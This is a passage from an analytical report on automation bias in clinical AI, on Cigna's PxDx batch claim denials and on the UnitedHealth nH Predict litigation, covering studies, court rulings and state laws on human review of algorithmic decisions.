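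Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison matters less where the law or the hospital requires a clinician to decide, because AI cannot make the decision alone there.

### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

Clinicians can catch what the AI misses only if they can do the work without it. The most discussed evidence that AI erodes this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

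Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. The centres then carried out some examinations with AI and some without. The researchers compared examinations without AI from before and after the change. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second group.

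The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they saw it in several centres and among most of the doctors, so one or two people are less likely to have caused it.

But the fall may have had causes other than doctors becoming used to AI, because it comes from comparing an earlier period with a later one. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. Once the centres had introduced AI, patients were assigned to it at random, but doctors were not randomly assigned to become used to it. Differences in patients' age and sex do not seem to explain the fall. The raw figures imply that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27%, and after adjustment for age and sex the fall was 31%. The researchers could not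 adjust for things they had not measured. They also had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, which would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

If AI did cause the fall, deskilling is only one possible reason. Within a few months, doctors might have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less carefully when the AI was off. A reminder or a few weeks without AI might reverse that change in attention, whereas lost skill would need retraining. Scimex quotes Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, describing it as the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. It is fair to call it the first, but one before-and-after comparison does not prove deskilling. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test them all without it. It should also include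 trainees, since AI may affect people differently if they have not yet acquired the skill.

A fall in unaided detection also has to be weighed against what AI adds when it is on. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of trials with more than 30,000 participants in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. If that gain of 8 points and the Polish loss of 6 both applied to one hospital, it would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in more than 43% of examinations, since

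$$8x > 6(1-x) \quad\text{when}\quad x > \tfrac{6}{14}.$$

The two figures come from different hospitals, so this is only an illustration, and it treats all adenomas as equally important. In the same meta-analysis, detection of advanced growths rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already found many adenomas, reports that most of the additional adenomas were tiny and that junior doctors benefited measurably. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return for better detection. But it would then need a plan for when the system is down, and it could no longer count on its doctors to notice what the system misses.

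### Testing the remedies

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that hospitals could reduce automation bias by showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Researchers have tested the first two ideas more than the third, with mixed results.

In the knee study, clinicians already saw the AI's confidence on a coloured indicator, and the researchers warned them beforehand not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses. Yet in part of the low-confidence range, they did worse with AI than without it. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the system had given no diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. It would have misled clinicians 77 times instead of 132, while the number of corrections would have fallen only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes would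 have fallen by 8.6%. Withholding a doubtful answer may therefore work better than labelling it as doubtful. However, this was a simulation, and the researchers chose the 16 scans using the same data on which they measured the benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

Evidence is firmer for a second opinion from other software. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which part of the display helped. Planted errors may also be easier for other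 models to detect than natural ones, since different models can make the same natural mistake.

Explaining the AI's output has helped clinicians less than advocates hoped. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which clinicians' accuracy fell from a baseline of 73% to 61.7% when the AI was systematically biased. Adding explanations raised accuracy to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. This result raises doubts about rules that rely on clinicians' ability to review the basis of a recommendation, such as the FDA's exemption for decision-support software.

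Some types of explanation seem to help people judge AI advice better than others. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises three earlier studies outside medicine. In one, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right. In another, showing which features had influenced the AI had the same effect, but showing similar examples improved people's decisions. In the third, people were better at telling language models' right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. An explanation is probably most useful when it gives the reader something to verify. Highlighting an area of an image adds little that could prove the AI wrong, because the radiologist already has the image.

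Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing so with 199 people recruited online. Participants had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some recorded their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. Together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing a suggestion and explanation immediately, but people still sometimes followed it.

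Recording a judgement first also lets a hospital that keeps both answers see how often its staff switch from right to wrong, as in the knee study, without setting up an experiment. But people who have committed to an answer may be more reluctant to give it up when the AI is right. In the knee study, the AI misled clinicians in 132 cases and corrected them in 833. A design that prevented half of the misleading cases would avoid 66 errors, but also preventing 8% of the corrections would cancel that benefit. The balance would be worse for radiologists like those Agarwal and colleagues studied, who already gave the AI too little weight.

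Participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit of these designs was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. A hospital that buys the product its clinicians prefer may therefore get the one that lets them copy the most errors.

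## Cigna's PxDx and claim denials signed in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, refused to pay for tests and treatments by signing denials in batches, without opening patients' files. According to former employees, the doctors had much less to look at than the radiologists who copied an AI's mistakes, who could always look at the scan themselves. The reporters relied on internal company records and interviews with former employees, several of them anonymous. Cigna, which insures or administers health plans for 18 million people, disputes the reporting, and no court has decided who is right.

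### From billing code to denial

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, later Cigna's chief medical officer, developed it with his team more than a decade ago. They listed tests and procedures, along with the diagnoses that would justify each one. A doctor's bill carries a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis. If software finds the pair on the list, Cigna pays the claim automatically, without human review. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims before denial.

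PxDx is more a matching rule than a learned model. It applies a list that people wrote, unlike nH Predict, a model that estimates how long patients will need nursing-home care. PxDx always gives the same result for the same two codes, and anyone with the list can check it. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". A fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna is right that PxDx is not AI.

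Software like this seldom makes a mistake in comparing codes. A denial is more likely to be wrong because the list omits a good reason for a test or because someone entered the wrong diagnosis code. To notice either error, a medical director needs to know why the patient's doctor ordered the test.

Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors saw no patient records. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed with it. The two accounts differ on how carefully the doctors looked, but Cigna doesn't list the patient's medical record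 among the items reviewed either. From those items, a doctor could confirm that the codes did not match, which the software had already established, but could seldom learn why.

A medical director signed a batch by applying one electronic signature to many denials. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, and said that 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

One of those denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, whose doctor suspected that he lacked vitamin D. A blood test in autumn 2021 confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". Van Terheyden appealed, and a second medical director upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors need the test to find one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

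RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, a trade-press response, objects that ProPublica's article never said which diagnosis codes the doctor had submitted. The criticism is fair because without the codes, readers can't tell whether Cigna's list was too narrow or the doctor's office had coded the test badly. In either case, the first medical director would have needed more than the codes to correct the error.

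### What an average of 1.2 seconds shows

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of physician time. According to an internal spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

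The average time per claim doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any particular claim. A doctor who spends a minute on a batch of 50 averages 1.2 seconds a claim, whether they skim the whole list or study one claim and ignore the other 49. If all 50 claims are for chemical peels with the same diagnosis, and Cigna doesn't accept that diagnosis for the procedure, a minute may be enough to decide them together.

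The average does, however, limit how many claims could have received real attention. For any length of time $t$ in seconds,

$$\text{share of claims given at least } t \text{ seconds} \le \frac{1.2}{t}.$$

The doctors could have spent a full minute on at most 2% of the claims, or about 6,000 of the 300,000, and only if they spent no time on the rest. They could have spent 10 seconds on at most 12%. So if the figure is correct, they cannot have seriously considered most of these claims individually.

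Cigna told the court that the 1.2-second average is inaccurate but did not offer another figure. ProPublica took the average from spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked, and did not explain how Cigna had measured the time. If the measured time left out some of the work, such as reading a policy before opening a batch, the true average would be longer, though it would have to be 50 times as long to reach one minute.

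A fast denial can still be correct, and no public figure shows how many of the 300,000 were wrong. After the article appeared, the chair of a congressional committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, pointed to Cigna's private Medicare plans. ProPublica reported that members of those plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance and won about 80% of those appeals. These figures don't show how often PxDx denials were wrong, because they cover a different kind of decision and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would go unchallenged, whether or not they were correct, unless a provider resubmitted the claim.

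### Cigna's reply

Cigna says in a statement that it uses PxDx to pay doctors faster for common, low-cost services. PxDx covers about 50 tests and procedures that are medically necessary only for certain diagnoses, such as dermabrasion, chemical peels and vitamin D tests. Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for vitamin D tests alone. The software approves 94% of the claims it checks, and PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. A provider can appeal a denial or resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code.

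Cigna also stresses that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. It says most patients pay nothing extra, because a provider in Cigna's network should not bill them for a claim denied through PxDx. It also says that savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Cigna (2023) adds in a press release that Medicare and other insurers use similar processes.

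According to ProPublica, Cigna complained that the article had described refusals to pay as refusals of care and had said that doctors had incentives to deny claims. ProPublica replied that it had said neither. Cigna also complained that the article gave the impression that PxDx handled every claim, although the article had stated that it did not. Cigna further objected that Muney's estimate that PxDx had saved "billions of dollars" gave the impression that the company had kept the money. ProPublica answered that Cigna had provided no evidence of how much it saved or passed on.

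In court, Cigna (2024) called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and quoted part of it in its own defence. According to the quoted passage, which is based on Muney's account, PxDx let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

Some of this reply is persuasive. If Cigna also paid 94% of claims without delay in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about 5 million claims, and it paid the other 4.7 million without delay. RACmonitor agrees that rules linking diagnoses to procedures are common, including in Medicare. ProPublica's comparison was narrower. It wrote that Medicare and Medicaid automatically stop payment for wrongly coded claims but do not reject payment on medical grounds.

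Faster payment does not explain every use of PxDx. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. According to an internal presentation, it was then paying for the test "for all conditions without review", so PxDx could hardly have made payment much faster. Officials expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Cigna added the test even though officials also expected a "negative customer experience".

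Muney explained the economics to ProPublica. Former executives said that processing a denial usually cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small claims had been cheaper than denying them. Before PxDx, Cigna therefore paid these claims without a careful medical review. PxDx made it cheap to deny them.

Cigna mostly defends the list, which may well be medically sound. Its arguments are a weaker defence of having a medical director sign the denials. If the codes are enough to decide a claim, the medical director's signature adds little. But Cigna allegedly promised members in its health plans that a medical director would decide their claims.

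### The California class action

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* began in July 2023, and six named plaintiffs later sought to represent everyone whose claims Cigna had denied in this way. They sued under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, both for the benefits themselves and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a plan according to its terms and in its members' interests. They also sued under California's unfair competition law.

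Cigna asked the court to dismiss all three. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed parts of two to proceed.

| Plaintiff | Service | Benefits | Fiduciary duty | Unfair competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung | Ultrasounds | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
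| Thornhill | Gene-expression test | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Bredlow | Fertility treatment | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Rentsch | Epidural injections | Dismissed | Proceeds | Dismissed |
| Dababneh | Vitamin D test | Dismissed | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Abbas | Surgical monitoring, epidural injection | Dismissed | Proceeds | Proceeds |

All six plaintiffs lost the claim for benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The first three also lost their other claims because PxDx had not processed their bills. A Cigna doctor stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three had received none, and they had no evidence against this. Rentsch brought his unfair-competition claim too late. According to the complaint, he had learned from a letter years earlier that PxDx had reviewed his insurance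 claim, but he did not know what that meant until he read ProPublica's article.

The fiduciary claim depends on the wording of the plans. The plaintiffs allege that under Cigna's policies "a Medical Director" decides what is medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors do make the decision, since the plaintiffs themselves describe doctors using PxDx to deny claims. Drozd disagreed, writing that even if he gave Cigna the most generous latitude to interpret its plans, their plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

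Drozd applied the same reasoning to a California statute that lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, refuse a treatment request as medically unnecessary. He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the state law. Drozd rejected this because ERISA lets states regulate insurance, and California's rule stops insurers from selling a cheaper policy that lets someone other than a licensed professional decide.

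For this ruling, Drozd had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations on both points as true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button or spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. In its answer about a month later, Cigna admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary but denied breaking the law.

Abbas dropped out on 12 August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). That leaves two plaintiffs, and only Dababneh still has an unfair-competition claim. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the two sides said Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They asked for deadlines of 15 October to question the company's last representative and 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a class. The court had already scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027.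 A similar case against Cigna, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut. Evidence from either case could settle how long medical directors spent on claims and what was on their screens.

### Would a stricter law stop batch signing?

California's rule that a licensed professional must decide was already in force when Cigna's doctors signed the 2022 denials. A former official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that colleagues had thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers approved it. Drozd's reading of the rule would prohibit the practice as the plaintiffs describe it, but he gave that reading only after Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade. A rule about who decides gives patients little protection if an insurer can argue that signing a denial counts as deciding it.

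Newer state laws also regulate how the human reviewer decides. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The law covers any software tool, so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its system is not an algorithm. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

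As worded, both laws rule out signing 50 denials at once on the basis of codes alone. But neither sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of claims per doctor. A medical director could open 50 files in a row, glance at each and sign, and an inspector would struggle to prove that the director had not exercised judgement. Both laws regulate insurance, so they generally do not bind employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company such as Cigna to process the claims.

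A minimum review time is easy to check, but a doctor can meet it by leaving a file open. The number of denials per doctor is harder to disguise, and Cigna already recorded it every month. A full-time doctor works about 330 hours in two months, enough for roughly 4,000 reviews of five minutes each. The medical director with 121,000 denials signed about 30 times that many. A regulator could identify the problem from that count without knowing what the doctor was thinking.

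Volume doesn't measure the quality of each review, and van Terheyden's first appeal shows that a doctor reviewing a single case can still give a poor reason. To check quality, an insurer could have independent doctors re-examine a sample of denials with the full medical record. It could also plant claims that should be paid among the denials and count how many the medical directors catch, as airports do when they test screeners with fictional threats.

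Proper review can be affordable. Reviewing 300,000 claims at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for two months. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, each review would cost $12.50, far less than the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each nerve test it refused.

Obtaining the medical record is harder, since a laboratory does not normally send it with its bill. When handling Thornhill's claim, which did not go through PxDx, Cigna asked for her medical records, had not received them two months later, and closed the claim without paying. A law that requires doctors to read the record therefore also needs to specify who must supply it and whether the insurer pays if it never arrives.

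## nH Predict and the dispute over who ends nursing-home cover

The nH Predict dispute concerns decisions made while patients are still in a nursing home, whereas Cigna's doctors signed PxDx denials after patients had had their tests. Members of UnitedHealth's insurance plans allege that the company let a computer forecast determine when it stopped paying for their care. UnitedHealth says that doctors made the decisions and that the forecast only helped staff to plan. No court has ruled on who is right.

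Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now belong to *Medicare Advantage* plans, which private insurers run under contract with the federal Medicare agency. The agency pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so a shorter stay saves the insurer money. *Post-acute care* is care after a hospital stay, for example at home, in a rehabilitation hospital or in a skilled nursing facility (a nursing home that provides nursing and therapy). Medicare can cover up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility. This cover lasts only while the patient needs daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, only such a facility can provide, so someone has to judge when that need has ended.

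### From forecast to notice

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for insurers. It began doing so for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, but both sides still use the old name in court.

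According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict uses data on past stays in skilled nursing facilities to estimate how long a new patient will stay, how much therapy they will have and how much function they will regain. It also estimates how much help they will need afterwards, whether they may have to return to hospital, and where similar patients went when they left.

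A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows the patient through the stay and uses the forecast to help decide when to review whether the patient still needs to be there. Coordinators cannot deny care. At each review, they collect records from the facility and either approve more days or refer the case to a medical director, who is a physician. If the medical director decides to end cover, the facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, normally at least two days before it ends. Only patients who appeal receive a detailed explanation.

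The medical director is a human in the loop, because cover ends only after a physician decides it should. UnitedHealth Group says medical directors review each patient's clinical information, apply Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict. If so, they base their decisions on far more information than Cigna's doctors allegedly had.

But a medical director sees only the cases that a coordinator refers, and the forecast can affect the timing of those referrals. Suppose two patients are in the same condition on day 14, but the software predicted a 14-day stay for one and a 21-day stay for the other. If the coordinator schedules reviews around those dates, the first patient's cover could end a week before anyone asks whether the second still needs care. The forecast would have influenced the outcome even if the medical director never looked at it. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set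 the dates using their own clinical judgement.

The company employs about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and 460 for requests to approve care in advance (*prior authorisation*). It also employs 122 medical directors, or one for about every 16 coordinators. If every coordinator referred one case a day, a medical director working eight hours would have 30 minutes for each case. If every coordinator referred four, the time would fall to seven and a half minutes. UnitedHealth's description of the process does not include the number of referrals, so the actual time per case could be longer or shorter.

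A forecast of how long someone will stay is also different from a judgement about how long they need care. Suppose five similar patients need 10, 12, 15, 18 and 30 days. Software that predicted the mean, 17 days, for each of them would be correct on average, but ending everyone's cover by day 17 would send two of them home too soon, one by 13 days. If naviHealth then trained the model on those shortened stays, its next forecasts would be even shorter.

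### Targets close to the forecast

The most serious allegation is that coordinators were not free to depart from the forecast. In November 2023, the health news site STAT, citing internal documents and interviews with former employees, reported that managers had told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length nH Predict predicted, and had narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. The UnitedHealth members suing the company allege in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that it disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the software's recommendations. UnitedHealth Group denies this in its latest formal response, the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

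If STAT's figures are right, the target was too tight for honest clinical judgement to meet. One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Suppose that a coordinator oversees 100 stays, that the forecasts are correct on average, and that individual stays typically differ from them by about 10 days (the standard deviation). The coordinator's average will then differ from the forecast by chance alone, with a standard deviation of

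$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{100}} = 1\text{ day}.$$

The target allows only 0.17 days either way. A coordinator who kept every patient for exactly as long as they needed would miss it more than 85% of the time. If managers objected only to stays that were too long, the coordinator would still miss it about 43% of the time. A coordinator relying on clinical judgement alone would need about 13,000 stays to come within 1% of the forecast 95% of the time. With only 100 stays, a coordinator could meet the target reliably only by letting the forecast influence when patients left.

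The 10-day figure is an assumption, and the result would be less extreme if stays varied less. A target for a whole region would also be easier to meet than one for each coordinator.

UnitedHealth Group argued in court that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because only medical directors deny care. It agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. That would remove one obvious pressure on the medical directors, but a coordinator with a target could still refer a case sooner, present it less favourably or stop looking for reasons to extend the stay. The medical director might then review the file carefully without knowing that a target had affected its contents.

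### The Senate's figures on denials

In October 2024, the Democratic majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how the insurers UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS handled requests for post-acute care. It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The plaintiffs cite this rise as evidence against nH Predict because it came after UnitedHealth began using the tool.

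The figures fit the plaintiffs' account but are weaker evidence than they seem. They measure refusals of prior authorisation, whereas most of the named plaintiffs complain that UnitedHealth ended their cover partway through a stay. UnitedHealth Group says that medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorisation, and that coordinators stopped using it for any prior-authorisation work in May 2023. It also says that it never used the tool for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which the overall rate includes. But the subcommittee found that refusals for skilled nursing facilities alone rose about ninefold, so the other facilities do not explain the whole increase.

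As well as changing its software during this period, UnitedHealth handed post-acute care to naviHealth, with new staff and procedures, and then bought the company. The pandemic also disrupted hospitals and nursing homes. Comparing UnitedHealth's rates before and after 2019 therefore cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of these other changes. A more informative study would compare similar patients whose insurers began using nH Predict at different times, which may be possible because naviHealth also works for other insurers.

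The subcommittee also examined other software at UnitedHealth, including a model for authorising care automatically. According to the report, reviewers in early tests of that model worked faster and denied more requests. The company attributed the additional denials to evidence missed in the first review, but automation bias could also explain them if reviewers accepted the software's reasons for denial too readily. To determine which explanation was right, UnitedHealth would have needed doctors who had not seen the software's output to re-examine those denials.

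Another proposal was a machine-learning tool to flag denials that patients were likely to appeal. An insurer could use the tool to correct mistakes early, but could also use it to take more care over patients likely to complain and less over everyone else. That second use would reduce successful appeals without making the insurer's decisions more accurate overall. UnitedHealth objects that these other tools have nothing to do with the lawsuit over nH Predict, and it is right on that narrow point.

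### What reversed appeals can prove

The original complaint alleged that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and news outlets turned this into a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. In their 2026 motion, the plaintiffs say that over 80% of prior authorisation denials were reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth Group denies that this is true of its own denials and says that some of the underlying allegations appear to rest on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market.

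Like the figures on appeals against Cigna, neither is an error rate, because few people appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. Patients appeal 50 of the wrong ones and six of the right ones, and the appeal body decides every case correctly. It reverses 50 of the 56 denials, or 89%, although only 10% of all denials were wrong. Now suppose a second insurer also issues 1,000 denials, but 900 are wrong and 56 patients, more or less at random, appeal. The appeal body would again reverse about 50, so the appeal results would look the same for both insurers.

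The appeals do set limits on the error rate. If patients appeal a share $a$ of denials, and the appeal body correctly reverses a share $r$ of those, then the share of all denials that were wrong, $w$, must satisfy

$$a\,r \le w \le 1 - a(1-r).$$

The lower limit assumes that every denial nobody appealed was right, and the upper limit that every one was wrong. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that people in Medicare Advantage plans appealed about 10% of prior authorisation denials in 2022 and that insurers fully or partly reversed about 83% of those. By this formula, between 8% and 98% of the denials were wrong. The complaint said that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, even if 90% of appeals succeeded, they would identify fewer than one denial in 500 as wrong.

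Even the lower limit may be too high, since some appeals succeed because a doctor sends records the insurer did not have. A patient's condition can also worsen between the notice and the appeal. But many people with a good case never appeal. Someone recovering in a nursing home may have two days' notice, no detailed explanation and no relative nearby to help. A patient who appeals and loses may also owe the facility for the extra days.

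A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. In each example above, 50 patients who appealed had been wrongly denied care. An insurer that took their cases seriously would check whether similar patients had given up.

### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The families of two deceased members brought the lawsuit in November 2023. One of the members was Gene Lokken of Wisconsin, who entered hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle and later moved to a nursing home. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth ended his cover there after about 19 days. UnitedHealth Group denies wrongdoing but admits that he received physical therapy in early July, that appeals were made on his behalf and that it did not cover the care he received after the denial.

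The plaintiffs now include several other members or their estates, and want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict. They allege that UnitedHealth cut off care in ten admissions, after about eight to 19 days. They call the stories "remarkably similar", but many patients need only a short stay, and lawyers choose plaintiffs whose cases resemble one another. It would be more useful to compare the day each patient's cover ended with the day the software had predicted. A close match for patients in very different conditions would be strong evidence that the forecast determined when cover ended.

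UnitedHealth also disputes some of the individual accounts. One plaintiff's estate says the company refused to authorise his care in a rehabilitation hospital, but UnitedHealth says its records show that it approved the request.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides them. Deciding them would have required him to rule on questions such as whether a patient was entitled to more care, which the Act reserves for Medicare's own appeals process. He allowed two claims to proceed, for breach of contract and of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. The court can decide those by comparing what UnitedHealth did with what its policy documents promised, so the plaintiffs could win without proving that any patient needed a longer nursing-home stay.

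According to the plaintiffs, the documents promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions "based on the appropriateness of care and services and existence of coverage". UnitedHealth Group treats the central question as whether nH Predict made decisions in place of physicians. But the wording also covers the basis for those decisions. If a coordinator ended a stay to meet a target, a member of the clinical staff would have been involved, but the decision would arguably have been made for the wrong reason. Tunheim has not ruled on that reading.

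UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of medical directors to deny the named plaintiffs' nursing-home care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. Her later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, set out what the company must hand over:

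| Subject | Must produce | Need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | How it works, its goals, who developed it, and whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions | Data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Staff | Performance, pay and disciplinary records for coordinators and medical directors, back to November 2017 | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth employees |
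| Money | Projected savings on post-acute care from buying naviHealth | General figures on revenue and profit |
| Oversight | Government investigations of AI in post-acute care, and the internal AI Review Board's work on nH Predict | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

The staff records matter most for the allegation about targets. Elkins rejected UnitedHealth's argument that only the medical directors' records were relevant, and she allowed the plaintiffs to compare practices before and after nH Predict was introduced. Without the source code, outside experts will find it harder to check how the software treats particular patients, but they don't need the code to find out whether managers punished staff for disagreeing with the software's output. Elkins expressly postponed the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

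UnitedHealth has since added a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally do not award damages for prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members paid too much for their plans because they were promised human review and did not get it. They objected that UnitedHealth had raised the defence too late, but Elkins let the company add it on 1 September 2026. The defence could defeat the claim for overpaid premiums without a ruling on how UnitedHealth used the software. According to the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the company also maintains that the Medicare Act bars the whole case, that the plaintiffs should have completed Medicare's appeals process first, and that they have sued the wrong companies.

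The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent a class and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may change. In the *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the other deadlines.

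UnitedHealth Group says it offered the plaintiffs records for a random sample of the people they want to represent, and that the plaintiffs never replied. With a sample of 400 stays, researchers could estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share that ended within a day of the forecast. They could also see whether that share rose when managers tightened the alleged target. Independent doctors could use the same records to judge how many patients still needed care, though the court doesn't have to answer that question.

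### Medicare's rule on algorithms

In April 2023, the Medicare agency adopted a rule that requires Medicare Advantage insurers to decide whether care is necessary based on each patient's circumstances. Insurers must consider the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. The rule took effect in January 2024, and the agency applied it to software like nH Predict in guidance issued that February. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it cannot end cover based on that prediction alone. Before issuing a notice ending cover, it must reassess the patient and find that they no longer meet the conditions for nursing-home care.

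The denials in the Lokken case date from 2022 to March 2024, so most came before the rule took effect. The surviving claims are about UnitedHealth's contracts, so a verdict would not settle whether the company followed the rule.

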